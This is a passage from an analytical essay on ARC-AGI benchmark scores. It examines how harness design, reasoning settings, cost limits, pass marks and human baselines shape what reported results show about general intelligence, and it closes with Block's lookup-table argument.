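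OpenAI published the first two scores, and Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) reported the other two in *Schema*. All four scores come from the same model on the same games, and only the software around the model (its harness) differed. Premise 3 is that the score belongs to the system said to be capable. Whether that is true of these scores depends on whether the claim is about the model alone or the model together with its harness.

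### What a harness does during a long game

A language model retains nothing between requests, so for every move the harness has to send it the instructions, a record of the game so far and the current grid. The model writes private reasoning and then a reply containing its move and any notes. The harness makes the move in the game, adds the new grid to the record and sends the next request.

Some harnesses delete the model's private reasoning after each move. On its next turn, the model can see the keys it pressed and the replies it wrote, but not the theories and plans behind them. Suppose that on move 12 a model works out that one key rotates a paint container, and plans to dip the container three moves later. On move 13 it can see that it pressed the key, but it has to work out the plan again unless it wrote the plan in its reply.

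The record also gets too long. ARC Prize's harness kept 175,000 characters, and a grid has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell there was room for only about 42 grids. People need about 50 moves for level 6 of the game vc33 alone. The harness deleted the oldest messages to make room for new ones, a method called rolling truncation, so a model could reach a late level with no record of the early ones, where it had learned the controls. The alternative is compaction, which replaces the older messages with a summary.

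More elaborate harnesses let a model run code, keep files or search for a plan before it moves.

### ARC Prize's first policy

When the games came out, the foundation's policy was to use no harness for official scores. Some program has to carry grids and moves back and forth, so the policy could not be applied literally. In practice, every model got the same short prompt, the truncated record and no tools.

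A team familiar with a benchmark's games can write its own strategies into the harness, the software around the model, and even the choice of tools can give the model useful hints. The score then partly measures the team's intelligence, as with Evans's ANALOGY program. *ARC-AGI-3* states that "future AGI systems will not need task-specific external handholding".

The foundation also had some evidence. It hired researchers to build harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tried the harnesses on the full public set, which the researchers had not seen. On a variant of the game tr87, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0% without a special harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On bp35, it scored 0% with or without it.

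The foundation concluded from this that models can read the grids and send moves well enough, so the format of the test does not explain their low scores. The 97.1% supports that. The foundation also concluded that a harness's success on games its builders have seen does not carry over to games they have not seen. The example fits this second conclusion badly, because tr87 was not one of the three games the researchers worked with. If anything, the harness's success carried over to tr87 but not to bp35, and two games can't show which outcome is more common.

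The same paper predicted that the best ideas from outside harnesses would end up inside the companies' own products. Its example was chain-of-thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering. Outsiders first used this technique with GPT-3, and OpenAI later built it into its o1 model. So the boundary between model and harness moves over time. It is also partly hidden from testers, because a company can run additional software behind its interface.

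### OpenAI's two settings

OpenAI's researchers were puzzled that a model that could finish Pokémon FireRed did so badly on small puzzle games. After reading ARC Prize's analysis of an earlier model's errors, they examined some of Sol's attempts and concluded that the harness caused much of the confusion, because it discarded the model's reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest moves once the record was full. OpenAI trains its models to work with access to their earlier reasoning, and ChatGPT and Codex both retain that reasoning and use compaction.

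Turning on both settings raised Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut its output to about a sixth of what it had been. The model wrote less because it no longer had to interpret the game from scratch on every turn. OpenAI reported only the combined effect on the score, so how much each setting contributed is unclear.

Both scores come from the public games. Sol's official score of 7.8% comes from the semi-private games, so comparing it with the 38.3% doesn't measure the effect of the two settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* also mixes public and semi-private scores when it compares the 38.3% with Claude Opus 5's official 30.2%, which is semi-private. With the minimal harness, Sol's semi-private score was 58% of its public score. If that ratio also held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, well below Opus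 5. This is a rough guess, but it shows that OpenAI's experiment didn't establish a lead.

Chollet accepted much of OpenAI's argument. He ruled out any harness made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that are open to every customer and were not developed for ARC-AGI-3. He acknowledged "a potential parity issue" when companies use different settings, but thought this tolerable if the foundation reports the settings and the cost. The Decoder also notes that ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Claude's interface already had, in which case the supposedly identical conditions favoured Anthropic.

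The minimal harness had also changed. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, a thread about a then-record score of 1.5%, ARC Prize announced that it had changed the default prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. At launch, the prompt had stated only that the model's whole reply would be carried to the next turn. This change probably explains little of the later rise in scores, but it means the March and September results do not come from exactly the same test.

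### GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses

By September the foundation had settled on two harnesses. ARC Prize's *Official Testing Policy* describes the Standard harness as a minimal interface, identical for every company, that lets a model carry forward notes it selects. The Provider Adapter uses the developer's own features for managing a long conversation. For Astra, these were the same two harnesses that OpenAI had tried in July.

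ARC Prize ran Astra on the semi-private games with both harnesses at six reasoning settings. Costs are rounded to the nearest $100:

| Reasoning setting | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
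| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |

The Provider Adapter gave a higher score for less money at every setting. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens with the adapter, and across all runs the adapter was about 3.7 times as fast.

With the Standard harness, Astra's score depended heavily on its notes, which it wrote in a compact shorthand of its own. In one game, "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" recorded planned changes to two coloured mechanisms. ARC Prize thought the notes unusually precise compared with other models', but they evidently preserved less information than the adapter did.

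The results with reasoning set to "none" are puzzling. If that setting really turns off private reasoning, the adapter had hardly any reasoning to preserve, yet the score still rose from 35.2% to 96.7%. Most of that gain would then have to come from something else, perhaps from summarizing old messages instead of deleting them. Oddly, Astra also did better with no reasoning than with a little when it used the Standard harness. Possibly a model without private reasoning reasons in the visible reply, which the Standard harness keeps, while a model on the low setting reasons in private and loses the result. ARC Prize does not explain the pattern, which may partly be chance, since the foundation runs each setting only once.

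The differences among the adapter scores also mean little, because each of the 55 semi-private games is worth 1.8 points, more than the gap between 98.6% and 99.9%. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a draft OpenAI sent to journalists gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6%, which matches the run at the maximum setting. The article also quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who criticize companies for repeating tests under different conditions until the number improves. Choosing the best of the six adapter runs raised Astra's score by 1.3 points over the maximum setting, while the choice of harness changed it by 37 points.

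All twelve runs also cost far more than $10,000, the limit for a single run under the foundation's testing policy. It seems that either the policy is out of date or the foundation made an exception for an important model. An exception would be slightly unfair to any company whose model had to stop at the limit.

### Comparisons that mix harnesses

After the launch, many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. The Next Web did too, but later corrected itself because Sol's score came from the Standard harness and Astra's from the Provider Adapter. Readers who see only these two scores will credit the new model with the whole 92-point difference. Replacing Sol with Astra on the Standard harness accounts for 55 of those points, and giving Astra the adapter accounts for the other 37.

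A 55-point gain with the same harness is still very large. The adapter has no matching figure because OpenAI tried its settings for Sol only on the public games.

The scores available in December show a second problem. Faisal gives Standard scores for three newer models:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

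The scores in the last column match those in ARC Prize's *Results* table, which lists one ARC-AGI-3 score for each model but not the harness used. Faisal attributes the OpenAI and Google scores to the adapter, and Anthropic's 97.7% presumably comes from the adapter too.

With the Standard harness, Fable 5.2 scores 81.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra scores 70.3%. With the adapter, GPT-6.2 scores 100% and Fable scores 97.7%. Comparing one model's Standard score with the other's adapter score would make whichever model had the adapter look far ahead. The adapter scores are all so close to the maximum that they hardly separate the models. The Standard scores differ more, but partly because some models take better notes than others.

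ARC Prize's table makes this mistake easy. It lists GPT-5.6's 7.78% and GPT-6.2's 100.00% in the same column, although the foundation's policy is to label the harness for each result. The foundation handled a similar case more clearly in 2025, when it listed the 54% that Poetiq's software reached on ARC-AGI-2 as a "refinement solution", separately from the 37.6% scored by Claude Opus 4.5, the best commercial model at the time (ARC Prize, 2025).

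Models tested with the same harness may still be tested at different reasoning settings. ARC Prize Foundation tested Opus 5 on the games only at "high" because it had little time before the release. With the Standard harness, Astra scored 8 points higher at "max" than at "high", so Opus 5's 30.2% may understate what that model could do.

### Schema and other results on the public games

In each game, Schema has the model write a program that predicts the next grid after any move. The harness replays every move so far and reports where the program's predictions were wrong, and the model revises the program. The harness can then use the program to search for a sequence of moves that should win, without using any moves in the real game. When it plays the sequence, it compares each new grid with the prediction and returns control to the model at the first mismatch.

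Zeng and colleagues compared Schema with each company's own coding software, which already lets a model run code and keep notes:

| Model | Coding software | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, max | 62.3% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 57.4% | 91.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% |

The same four configurations scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with ARC Prize's minimal harness. Fable 5 with Schema finished all 25 games in 57% as many moves as the human baseline.

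None of these results counts as a pass, because the pass mark applies only to the unpublished games. Schema's builders could study all 25 public games while they worked, and even without meaning to, they would have kept features that helped on those games and dropped others. Zeng and colleagues also reported their own scores, which ARC Prize did not verify. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard*, the foundation verifies self-reported scores only in extraordinary cases.

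Some public-set scores are even weaker evidence. Agno, which makes software for building AI agents, reported scores of 100% but explained that the agent had reused what it learned in earlier runs. Agno also gave one model knowledge that another had gathered. The test is supposed to measure performance on a first encounter, though Agno's method is a reasonable way to show that an agent can learn from experience.

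Schema is more interesting than a program that replays recorded moves because some evidence suggests it helps on other tests. Zeng and colleagues also tested it on DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules. GPT-6 Astra, at its medium setting, won 11 of the 21 public games with a basic harness and 19 with Schema. These games were public too, but they don't resemble coloured grids, so Schema can't consist only of tricks for ARC-AGI-3.

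The researchers then removed parts of Schema one at a time and tested Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the highest human move counts:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Without checking the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| Without searching for a plan | 59.2% |
| With a written description instead of a program | 58.8% |
| Without stopping at a failed prediction | 52.4% |

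The last row bears most on premise 3. Without the automatic stop, Opus often continued with a plan after the game had shown that the plan's assumptions were wrong. In one level it assumed it could reuse a refuelling station, made 42 more moves after the first failed prediction, and ran out of energy. Such moves made up 58% of the total across the ten games. Zeng and colleagues conclude that leading models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments but need the right harness to use it. That seems right about writing the programs, which the models did themselves. But understanding an unfamiliar environment also includes knowing when to abandon a failed theory, and the researchers supplied that part through the automatic stop.

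### Model, product or engineering

ARC Prize holds that a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the Standard harness. This view has some merit, because the prompt states that the model's reply will carry over to the next turn, so a very adaptable system would write down whatever it will need. Astra did this well enough to score 62.7%, and a system that did it perfectly would not need the adapter.

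However, the foundation's testing policy is also meant to give people and machines the same procedure, and by that standard the Provider Adapter seems fairer. The human testers could remember what they had been thinking a moment earlier, so they did not have to rely on their own notes. They might have scored lower if they had. The Standard harness therefore also tests how well a model works from its notes, which the human baseline does not measure.

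A model's score in a harness that runs code also isn't comparable with the score of a person playing unaided, even if the model writes the code itself. ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, an outside harness that let it write and run programs. In a maze game with guards, Astra built one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the guards' patrols. The foundation treats these results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because its human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a scratch pad.

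Whether to credit the model or the software around it depends on the claim. To show that one model learns new games better than another, both need to be tested with the same harness and similar reasoning settings. The ranking can change between ARC Prize's two harnesses, so it helps to look at results from both.

If the claim is about what a customer can get, the right thing to test is the product, including the adapter. The Next Web reports that any developer can call the features the adapter uses, so its argument that an assembled system scored 99.9% while OpenAI sells a model is too strong.

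A model with added software, such as memory, can still be a candidate for general intelligence if the same software is used unchanged on the next unfamiliar task. OpenAI's two settings meet this condition because they were already part of ChatGPT and Codex, so premise 3 mostly holds for Astra's 99.9% if "the system" means Astra with those settings. The premise fails for a harness that people have to redesign for each new kind of problem, because those people are doing some of the adapting. Schema is somewhere in between, and a run on the hidden games would help to place it.

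Contest results support another claim, about what a skilled team can achieve with an available model and a small budget. Frieder modified the software that runs the model so that the model kept its working state between tool calls. This change and the agent's note files address the same memory loss that OpenAI found in the official harness. Frieder had to build much of the solution by hand, so his high scores on the public leaderboards partly measure his engineering.

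## Where the pass mark is set and what human level means

Even without leaks, special preparation or outside help, a score can show little about generality if the pass mark is in the wrong place. Premise 4 is that the mark separates general systems from non-general ones. People are the only agreed example of general intelligence, so designers usually defend a mark by pointing to human scores. On ARC-AGI-2, people score about 50% or 100%, depending on how one counts, and neither figure matches the pass mark of 85%.

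### Where 85% came from

ARC Prize opened its first contest in June 2024 and offered a grand prize for scoring 85% on the private tasks of ARC-AGI-1. Its website at first described 85% as the average human score on the public evaluation tasks. A reader pointed out that nobody had published such a figure, because earlier studies had tested people only on the public training tasks, which are easier. ARC Prize (2024) corrected the mistake about a day after the launch and called the target "somewhat arbitrary". The organisers had considered marks of 95% to 100%. They settled on 85% partly because of the earlier studies, and partly because it seemed high enough to count as solving the test while leaving room for flawed tasks.

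They were probably referring to *Fast and Flexible* (2021), in which Aysja Johnson and colleagues gave people 40 of the training tasks. The average participant solved 84%.

*H-ARC* (2024), a much larger study released three months after the contest opened, tested 1,729 people online on ARC-AGI-1 tasks. On average they solved 76% of the training tasks they tried but only 64% of the public evaluation tasks, even with three attempts at each, one more than ARC's rules allow. The 85% pass mark was therefore about 20 points above the average person's score on the public evaluation tasks. The foundation kept the same mark in 2025, when it replaced the puzzles with harder ones.

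ARC Prize was clearer about what a pass would mean, writing in the same update that beating the test was "necessary, but not sufficient" for AGI. It compared a solution to the discovery of the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, which researchers then had to scale up for years. But it also predicted, more boldly, that a solution would at a minimum fix the errors and inconsistency that stop people from trusting AI products.

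### What 102 out of 120 can show

The private set of ARC-AGI-2 has 120 tasks, so a system needs to solve 102 to pass. If the tasks are like a random sample from a larger pool, a system that solves exactly 102 could plausibly have a success rate between about 78% and 90% on the whole pool (the 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for proportions).

The same uncertainty affects who passes:

| Share of the whole pool that a system would solve | Chance of getting at least 102 of 120 |
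|---|---|
| 75% | under 1% |
| 80% | 10% |
| 85% | 56% |
| 90% | 97% |

The pass mark reliably separates systems that solve 75% of tasks from systems that solve 90%, but it can't separate 84% from 86%, a difference of two or three tasks. A tester would need about 5,000 tasks for each system to detect a gap that small four times out of five, or somewhat fewer if both systems attempted the same tasks.

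In February 2026, Google announced that Gemini 3 Deep Think had scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, half a task short of the 102 needed for 85%. A critical LessWrong post, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, rounds the score to 85%. The half task would matter for a prize, because a contest needs a cutoff, but it should not change what anyone believes about the model.

### The human studies

Four sets of human results bear on where the mark should be:

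| Test | People | Pay | Average success | Success by at least one or two people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1, private tasks | 2 | Unknown | 97% and 98% | 100% between them |
| ARC-AGI-1, public tasks (*H-ARC*) | 1,729 | $10 for five tasks, plus a possible $1 bonus | 76% (training), 64% (evaluation) | 98.8% of tasks, by at least one |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 407 | $115–150 per session, plus $5 per solved task | 62% of all attempts | 100% of tasks, by at least two |
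| ARC-AGI-3 | 486 | $115–140 per session, plus $5 per finished game | 42% of plays of the public games | 100% of games, by at least two |

Sessions for the last two tests lasted 90 minutes. The technical paper for ARC-AGI-3 gives 486 participants, but ARC Prize gives 458 in its account of the human data. The 42% comes from adding up ARC Prize's results for the 25 public games, where people finished 145 of 342 plays. The rate for the hidden games may well be lower, since the technical paper describes them as significantly harder for people too.

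Even on one test, the average human score depends on which tasks are counted and how the results are grouped. Chollet and colleagues recorded 13,405 attempts at ARC-AGI-2 test inputs, including candidates that they later dropped, and 62% of the attempts succeeded. On the tasks they kept, the success rate was 66%, or 75% when grouped by task. These tasks include the public training set, much of which is easy. For the 120 semi-private tasks used to compare companies' models, *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* estimates from a chart that about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it, which makes the average 53% at most.

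The choice of average also matters when comparing people's scores across tests. Vahdati and colleagues judged AI systems on ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 against a fall in human accuracy from 76% to 60%, but the 76% seems to come from the easier training tasks. If the starting point is 64% instead, people lost only about 6% of their score. The most robust AI system in the comparison lost 23%, so it then looks less adaptable than people.

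Low averages don't show what people could do if they tried hard. Chollet and colleagues counted any task that a participant viewed for more than five seconds as an attempt. The pay also encouraged people to skip hard tasks, as the LessWrong post points out. A successful ARC-AGI-2 attempt took a median of 2.2 minutes and could earn $5, so someone who spent ten minutes on one hard puzzle could lose about $20 from easier ones. In the ARC-AGI-3 sessions, people had about 20 minutes per game, but *ARC-AGI-3* reports that unsuccessful attempts lasted a median of only 5.9 minutes. Many of those players probably gave up early, even though the designers had excluded sessions that people rushed through with little effort.

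Human baselines on other tests can be even less certain. SimpleBench, a set of more than 200 multiple-choice questions about everyday situations, has a human baseline of 83.7% from nine people. A claim on its website that people still did better than every model, including Claude Fable at 81.9%, has since been crossed out. If the nine people's scores had a standard deviation of around 10 points, the baseline had a standard error of over three points, so the 1.8-point lead may have been due to chance.

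### How people can score both 100% and about half

ARC Prize's leaderboard lists humans at 100% on ARC-AGI-2. This means that at least two testers solved each task, or at least one of its test inputs, though not necessarily that any one person solved them all.

Suppose ten people attempt the same five tasks, and a different pair solves each one. Every task passes the two-person rule, so the panel scores 100%. But each person solved only one of the five tasks, so the average and best individual scores are both 20%.

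The results for ka59, the ARC-AGI-3 game about matching and pushing shapes, show the same thing with real players. Of the ten who tried it, three finished all seven levels, one finished six, one finished five, two finished one, and three finished none. Even if all ten had matched the human baseline for moves on every level they completed, their average under the foundation's formula would have been 44%. The baseline also leaves out players who got stuck. momom2 complained that the technical paper doesn't analyze how many people finish or whether people average 100%. The foundation later released human replays, which show that people don't average 100% on the public games.

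The two-person rule also lets some very hard tasks through by luck. If only one person in ten can solve a task, there is about a 26% chance that at least two people in a panel of ten will solve it. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed* makes this point without the calculation and notes that, by its reading of the published chart, more than 300 candidate tasks failed the rule. With so many hard candidates, some that passed were probably too hard for most people.

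The post also considers a more serious possibility, that some tasks have several equally good answers. ARC Prize had acknowledged that certain tasks were ambiguous and needed both of the permitted guesses. If many tasks had more equally good answers than guesses, even a perfect solver would lose points by chance. OpenAI's reported 95.0% for GPT-6 Astra makes this unlikely, barring a leak, because a system can't guess correctly on many such tasks. People's low average is therefore more likely due to difficulty and lack of effort than to bad puzzles. The post predicted that no system would ever score above 95%, and Astra's score equals that limit.

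The date on which AI reached human level on ARC-AGI-2 depends on which of these standards one uses. AI passed the average tester in late 2025, when Poetiq's software reached 54% with Gemini 3 Pro, and reached the 85% mark in 2026. No system has yet matched the human panel, although a panel of different AI systems might. Comparing one system with the panel is not quite fair, because the panel's result combines the work of several people. The 98% that the leaderboard gives for people on ARC-AGI-1 is easier to interpret because one person scored it, though nobody has said who that person was or how typical they were.

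The main consequence for premise 4 is that most people would probably fail an 85% mark on ARC-AGI-2 on their first visit, which makes failure weaker evidence against generality. Suppose that only 10% of general systems would pass, and 5% of non-general ones. A 10% prior probability that a system is general should then rise to about 18% after a pass and fall to 9.5% after a fail. A fail is strong evidence against generality only if general systems would also persist at the tasks. Machines usually do, so motivated people are probably the better comparison, but nobody has published a typical motivated person's score.

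### o3 and the cost of a pass

An AI system first scored above 85% on ARC-AGI-1 in December 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) reports that a preview version of OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the benchmark's 100 semi-private tasks with six samples per task, and 87.5% with 1,024 samples per task and about 172 times as much computation.

Only the first run was within the public leaderboard's $10,000 limit, and neither run met the contest's rules for the grand prize. The higher score has a 95% interval of about 80% to 93%, so its lead over the pass mark was not statistically significant. OpenAI had trained this version of o3 on 75% of the public training tasks, and the foundation had not tested a version without that training.

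Chollet called the result a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. In the same post he wrote that passing ARC-AGI "does not equate to achieving AGI" and that he did not think o3 was AGI. His reasons were that o3 still failed some tasks that people find very easy, and that early tests suggested it might score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2 even with a large budget, while a smart person would score over 95% without training. OpenAI released a different version of o3 the following April, which scored 3.0% on ARC-AGI-2 at its medium setting. Chollet's figure for a smart person has less support, since the later study published averages and no such individual score.

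The o3 case shows that the meaning of a mark depends heavily on the cost limit. A pass without a limit shows that a system can find the answers with enough searching. A tight limit makes brute force harder, so a pass under one shows that the system can find the answers without trying very many possibilities.

In June 2024, ARC Prize defended its contest limits by arguing that intelligence is efficiency, and quoted Chollet's 2019 paper in support. But neither the quoted passage nor his formula for intelligence includes computation. The foundation's better argument is that if efficiency did not count, a plain search through a tree of possibilities could pass, and people evidently don't solve puzzles that way.

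A dollar limit is a poor measure of how much a model searches, because prices change. OpenAI had not set a price for o3 when ARC Prize tested it. ARC Prize's post now uses the price of a later model, o3-pro, and gives $26 per task for the smaller run and $4,560 for the larger. In their ARC-AGI-2 paper, Chollet and colleagues put the same runs at $200 and $20,000 per task. At $200 per task, the smaller run would have cost $20,000, which exceeds the $10,000 limit. Whether o3's score of 75.7% qualified for the leaderboard therefore depends on which prices are used.

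The cost of human answers is also uncertain. Chollet estimated that a person costs roughly $5 per task, but that covers only the bonus. In the ARC-AGI-2 study, people solved about 16 test inputs per session. Spreading the attendance fee over those adds $7 to $9 each, so a human answer costs perhaps $12 to $14. On the price list more favorable to o3, its smaller run was only about twice as expensive as people.

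### Right on average and right every time

A system can meet a pass mark for average accuracy without being dependable. A model that scores 97% might fail the same 3% of questions every time, or it might occasionally fail any question. In the first case, a user can learn to avoid the model's weak spots, but in the second, the user has to check all of its work.

In November 2026 Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, released a test at Google to measure this difference. Its 544 prompts are meant to be easy to explain, easy to solve, and surprising to get wrong. One shows a picture and asks how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The prompts come in 136 families of four close variants. The same answers from the five best of 18 models can be summarized in three ways:

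| What counts as success | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Being right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Being right at least once in four answers within a family | 100% |
| Being right in all four | 85.8% on average (80.5% to 92.4%) |

The second row resembles how ARC Prize credits its human panel, and by that standard the models get a perfect score. The third row is closer to what an employer would want to know.

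Much of the drop from the first row to the third comes from multiplying probabilities. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get four answers in a row right about 89% of the time. If the models had failed on the same few families every time, the third figure would have stayed near 97%. The errors therefore seem to be scattered across families, which makes them hard to predict. Still, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, where extra reasoning helped much less than on text.

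We can't conclude from these numbers that people are more dependable. Four people answered each of 315 candidate prompts without tools, and the average person was right 80.3% of the time. The researchers then dropped every prompt that fewer than three of the four had solved, along with some others, and *Humanity's First Exam* reports 90.8% on the remaining 136. Because the same answers were used to choose the prompts, new people would probably score a little lower. On a single try, the best models did better than individual people, even though the questions were chosen to be easy for people. Nobody answered all four variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the 85.8%.

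ARC's rules are more forgiving than either of the stricter rows, because a solver gets two attempts at each grid and needs only 85%. Such a mark could not have supported the 2024 prediction that solving ARC would make AI trustworthy. A system that is right 85% of the time at each step would finish a 20-step job without an error about 4% of the time, and even at 97% per step it would do so only 54% of the time. Systems have now passed the mark, but the best models are still inconsistent on simple questions by Kelly and colleagues' measure.

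### Whether the goalposts moved

Critics often complain that whenever AI passes a test, people decide that the test never measured intelligence. ARC Prize is an easy target for this complaint. Its benchmark has AGI in its name, and it has published three versions, each presented as a measure of the distance to AGI. When Astra all but reached the maximum on the third, the foundation announced that this was not AGI and that it was thinking about a fourth. *ARC-AGI-3* even calls the gap between AI and human-level AGI "definitionally a moving target". (The name is partly an accident. Chollet published the puzzles as ARC, and Chollet and colleagues explain that the longer name was meant to avoid confusion with other AI benchmarks.)

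The record supports the narrower point that the foundation did not change its mind after the fact. In June 2024, six months before o3's result, it wrote that passing was not sufficient for AGI. It was working on the second version in 2021 and on the third by December 2024. In March 2026, when every leading model scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, it was planning a new version every year through the fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), a report on an interview. It also made one mark easier for AI to reach by replacing the second-best player with the median player as the ARC-AGI-3 baseline.

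A better version of the complaint is that the foundation never said what result would persuade it. If passing a test is necessary but not sufficient for AGI, and a harder test always follows, then a low score counts against AGI while a high score only leads to the next test. An organisation that looks each year for the largest remaining gap will also nearly always find one. The gaps can still be real, but a new low score is little evidence of whether they are getting smaller.

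Each version of ARC-AGI has lasted less time than the one before. ARC-AGI-1 came out in 2019, and a system first exceeded 85% five years later. ARC-AGI-2 lasted about eleven months before Deep Think came within half a task of the mark. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from under 1% to 99.9% in less than six months, although the two scores came from different harnesses. The foundation could answer much of the complaint by publishing, before the next version launches, how much a given score would change its estimate of how likely a system is to be general.

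### A standard with no pass mark

Chollet proposed a different kind of standard in the o3 post. He wrote that AGI will have arrived once nobody can devise a task that is "easy for regular humans but hard for AI". In January 2026 Chollet and colleagues adopted this as a definition, under which AGI had not yet been achieved. They described their method as a loop in which they build tasks that are easy for people and hard for AI, wait for AI to catch up, and repeat until no such tasks remain.

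A standard that keeps adding new tasks avoids the main problem with any fixed test, which is that developers can prepare for it. Releasing a new version after each pass isn't cheating under this standard, because the search for new tasks is the test. A narrow system would have great difficulty meeting the standard, because anyone could find a simple task outside the system's specialty that it would fail.

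If human level means that no task remains that is easy for people but hard for AI, an obvious objection is that nobody could show that this standard had been met. A single such task proves that the gap still exists, but failing to find one may mean only that the test designers ran out of ideas. Science accepts many claims of this form, such as that no machine can run forever without energy. But that claim is supported by a well-tested theory as well as by failed attempts, and there is no comparable theory of which tasks people find easy.

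Failed attempts can still provide limited evidence. If designers try n independent ideas for a task and none reveals a gap between people and AI, a rule of thumb gives 95% confidence that the share of such ideas that would reveal one is below 3 ÷ n. The foundation tried 414 candidate games on people for ARC-AGI-3. If AI had matched people on all 414, that would have suggested that fewer than 1% of similar ideas could reveal a gap. The result would cover only the kinds of ideas these designers have, so there is good reason to invite designers with very different backgrounds.

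The standard also depends on someone deciding what "easy" and "hard" mean, as a pass mark does. If a task counts as easy when two people in ten succeed, as in ARC's studies, the search includes tasks that most people fail, but if nearly everyone must succeed, many ARC games would not qualify. The prompts in *Humanity's First Exam* are a borderline case. They are easy for people and not hard for the best models on a single try, but it is unknown whether models find them harder than people do to get right every time. The standard also covers only what ordinary people find easy. A system could meet it and still be unable to do things that take a person ten years to learn, although the foundation's own definition of AGI includes any skill that a human can acquire.

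ARC-AGI-4, due in early 2027, will make this approach harder to maintain. Faisal reports that the foundation is aiming it at the "invention gap", meaning tasks that require new ideas. In its September post on Astra, ARC Prize wrote that it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system makes itself better. Ordinary people don't find either easy. The designers will have to find small inventions that most visitors to a testing centre can make in 20 minutes, or give up the rule that the tasks must be easy for people. They will also need a new way to score, because an open-ended problem has no answer grid to match and no final level to reach.

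## Whether right answers come from the intended reasoning

A solver can get a grid puzzle right for the wrong reason. Suppose the rule is to delete the top and bottom shapes, and in every example these are also the two smallest. A solver that deletes the two smallest shapes will still be right if the same is true in the test grid. Premise 5 is that this rarely happens, and that right answers come from the ability the test is meant to measure.

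In psychology, construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability it is said to measure, and reliability is the consistency of its results. Measuring someone's head with a tape gives nearly the same number every time, so it is reliable, but it has almost no validity as a test of intelligence. Similarly, if a model scored 95% on ARC-AGI-2 in every run, the score would be reliable, but that consistency would not establish what the score measures.

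### A machine that looks up every answer

The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that passes a test with no intelligence at all. He was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, that a machine is intelligent if it can reply sensibly to anything a judge types. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A test of fixed length allows only a finite number of typed conversations.
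2. People with unlimited time could therefore list every conversation in which one side's replies are all sensible.
3. A machine could store the list. After each message from the judge, it would find a stored conversation that begins the same way and type the next line.
4. This machine would pass the test, whatever the judge typed.
5. The machine has no intelligence, because it only looks things up. Any intelligence in its replies belongs to the people who wrote the list.
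6. Intelligent behaviour is therefore not enough for intelligence. It also matters how a system produces the behaviour.

One objection is that nobody could build the machine. English text carries roughly one bit of information per letter, so there are about 2³⁰⁰, or 10⁹⁰, plausible passages of 300 letters, while the observable universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. Listing grid puzzles is no easier, since a single nine-by-nine grid can be coloured in 10⁸¹ ways with ten colours. Block answered, in a passage quoted on the podcast site Podchaser, that the machine only has to be logically possible, because his opponents were offering an analysis of the concept of intelligence. That is a fair answer to a definition, but it doesn't help anyone judge a real test-taker.

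Other critics dispute the last two steps. Hanoch Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine lacks intelligence but argues that we can tell this from its linguistic behaviour rather than its inner workings. Legg and Hutter, who don't care whether an agent looks up its answers in a gigantic table, would presumably reject step 5.

Small lookup tables do exist, such as ARC Prize's program that replays recorded moves in the published ARC-AGI-3 games. A table like this fails on new, secret items, because its builder would have to cover every item the designers might have written. Frieder's contest system ran on processors with 96 gigabytes of memory, less than 10¹² bits, and solved 87% of the grid puzzles behind the public leaderboard. It can't have stored more than a negligible fraction of the possible puzzles, so it must have worked out most of its answers.

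Block's argument still supports the general point that two systems can give the same answers by different processes. Many methods are neither a lookup table nor real understanding, such as the brute-force searches that solved nearly half of the old private ARC tasks. These methods fail on problems that the intended ability would handle. Researchers can therefore expose a real shortcut by finding a problem it gets wrong, whereas Block's imaginary machine never fails within its test and could be exposed only by looking inside it.

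### Asking for the rule as well as the answer

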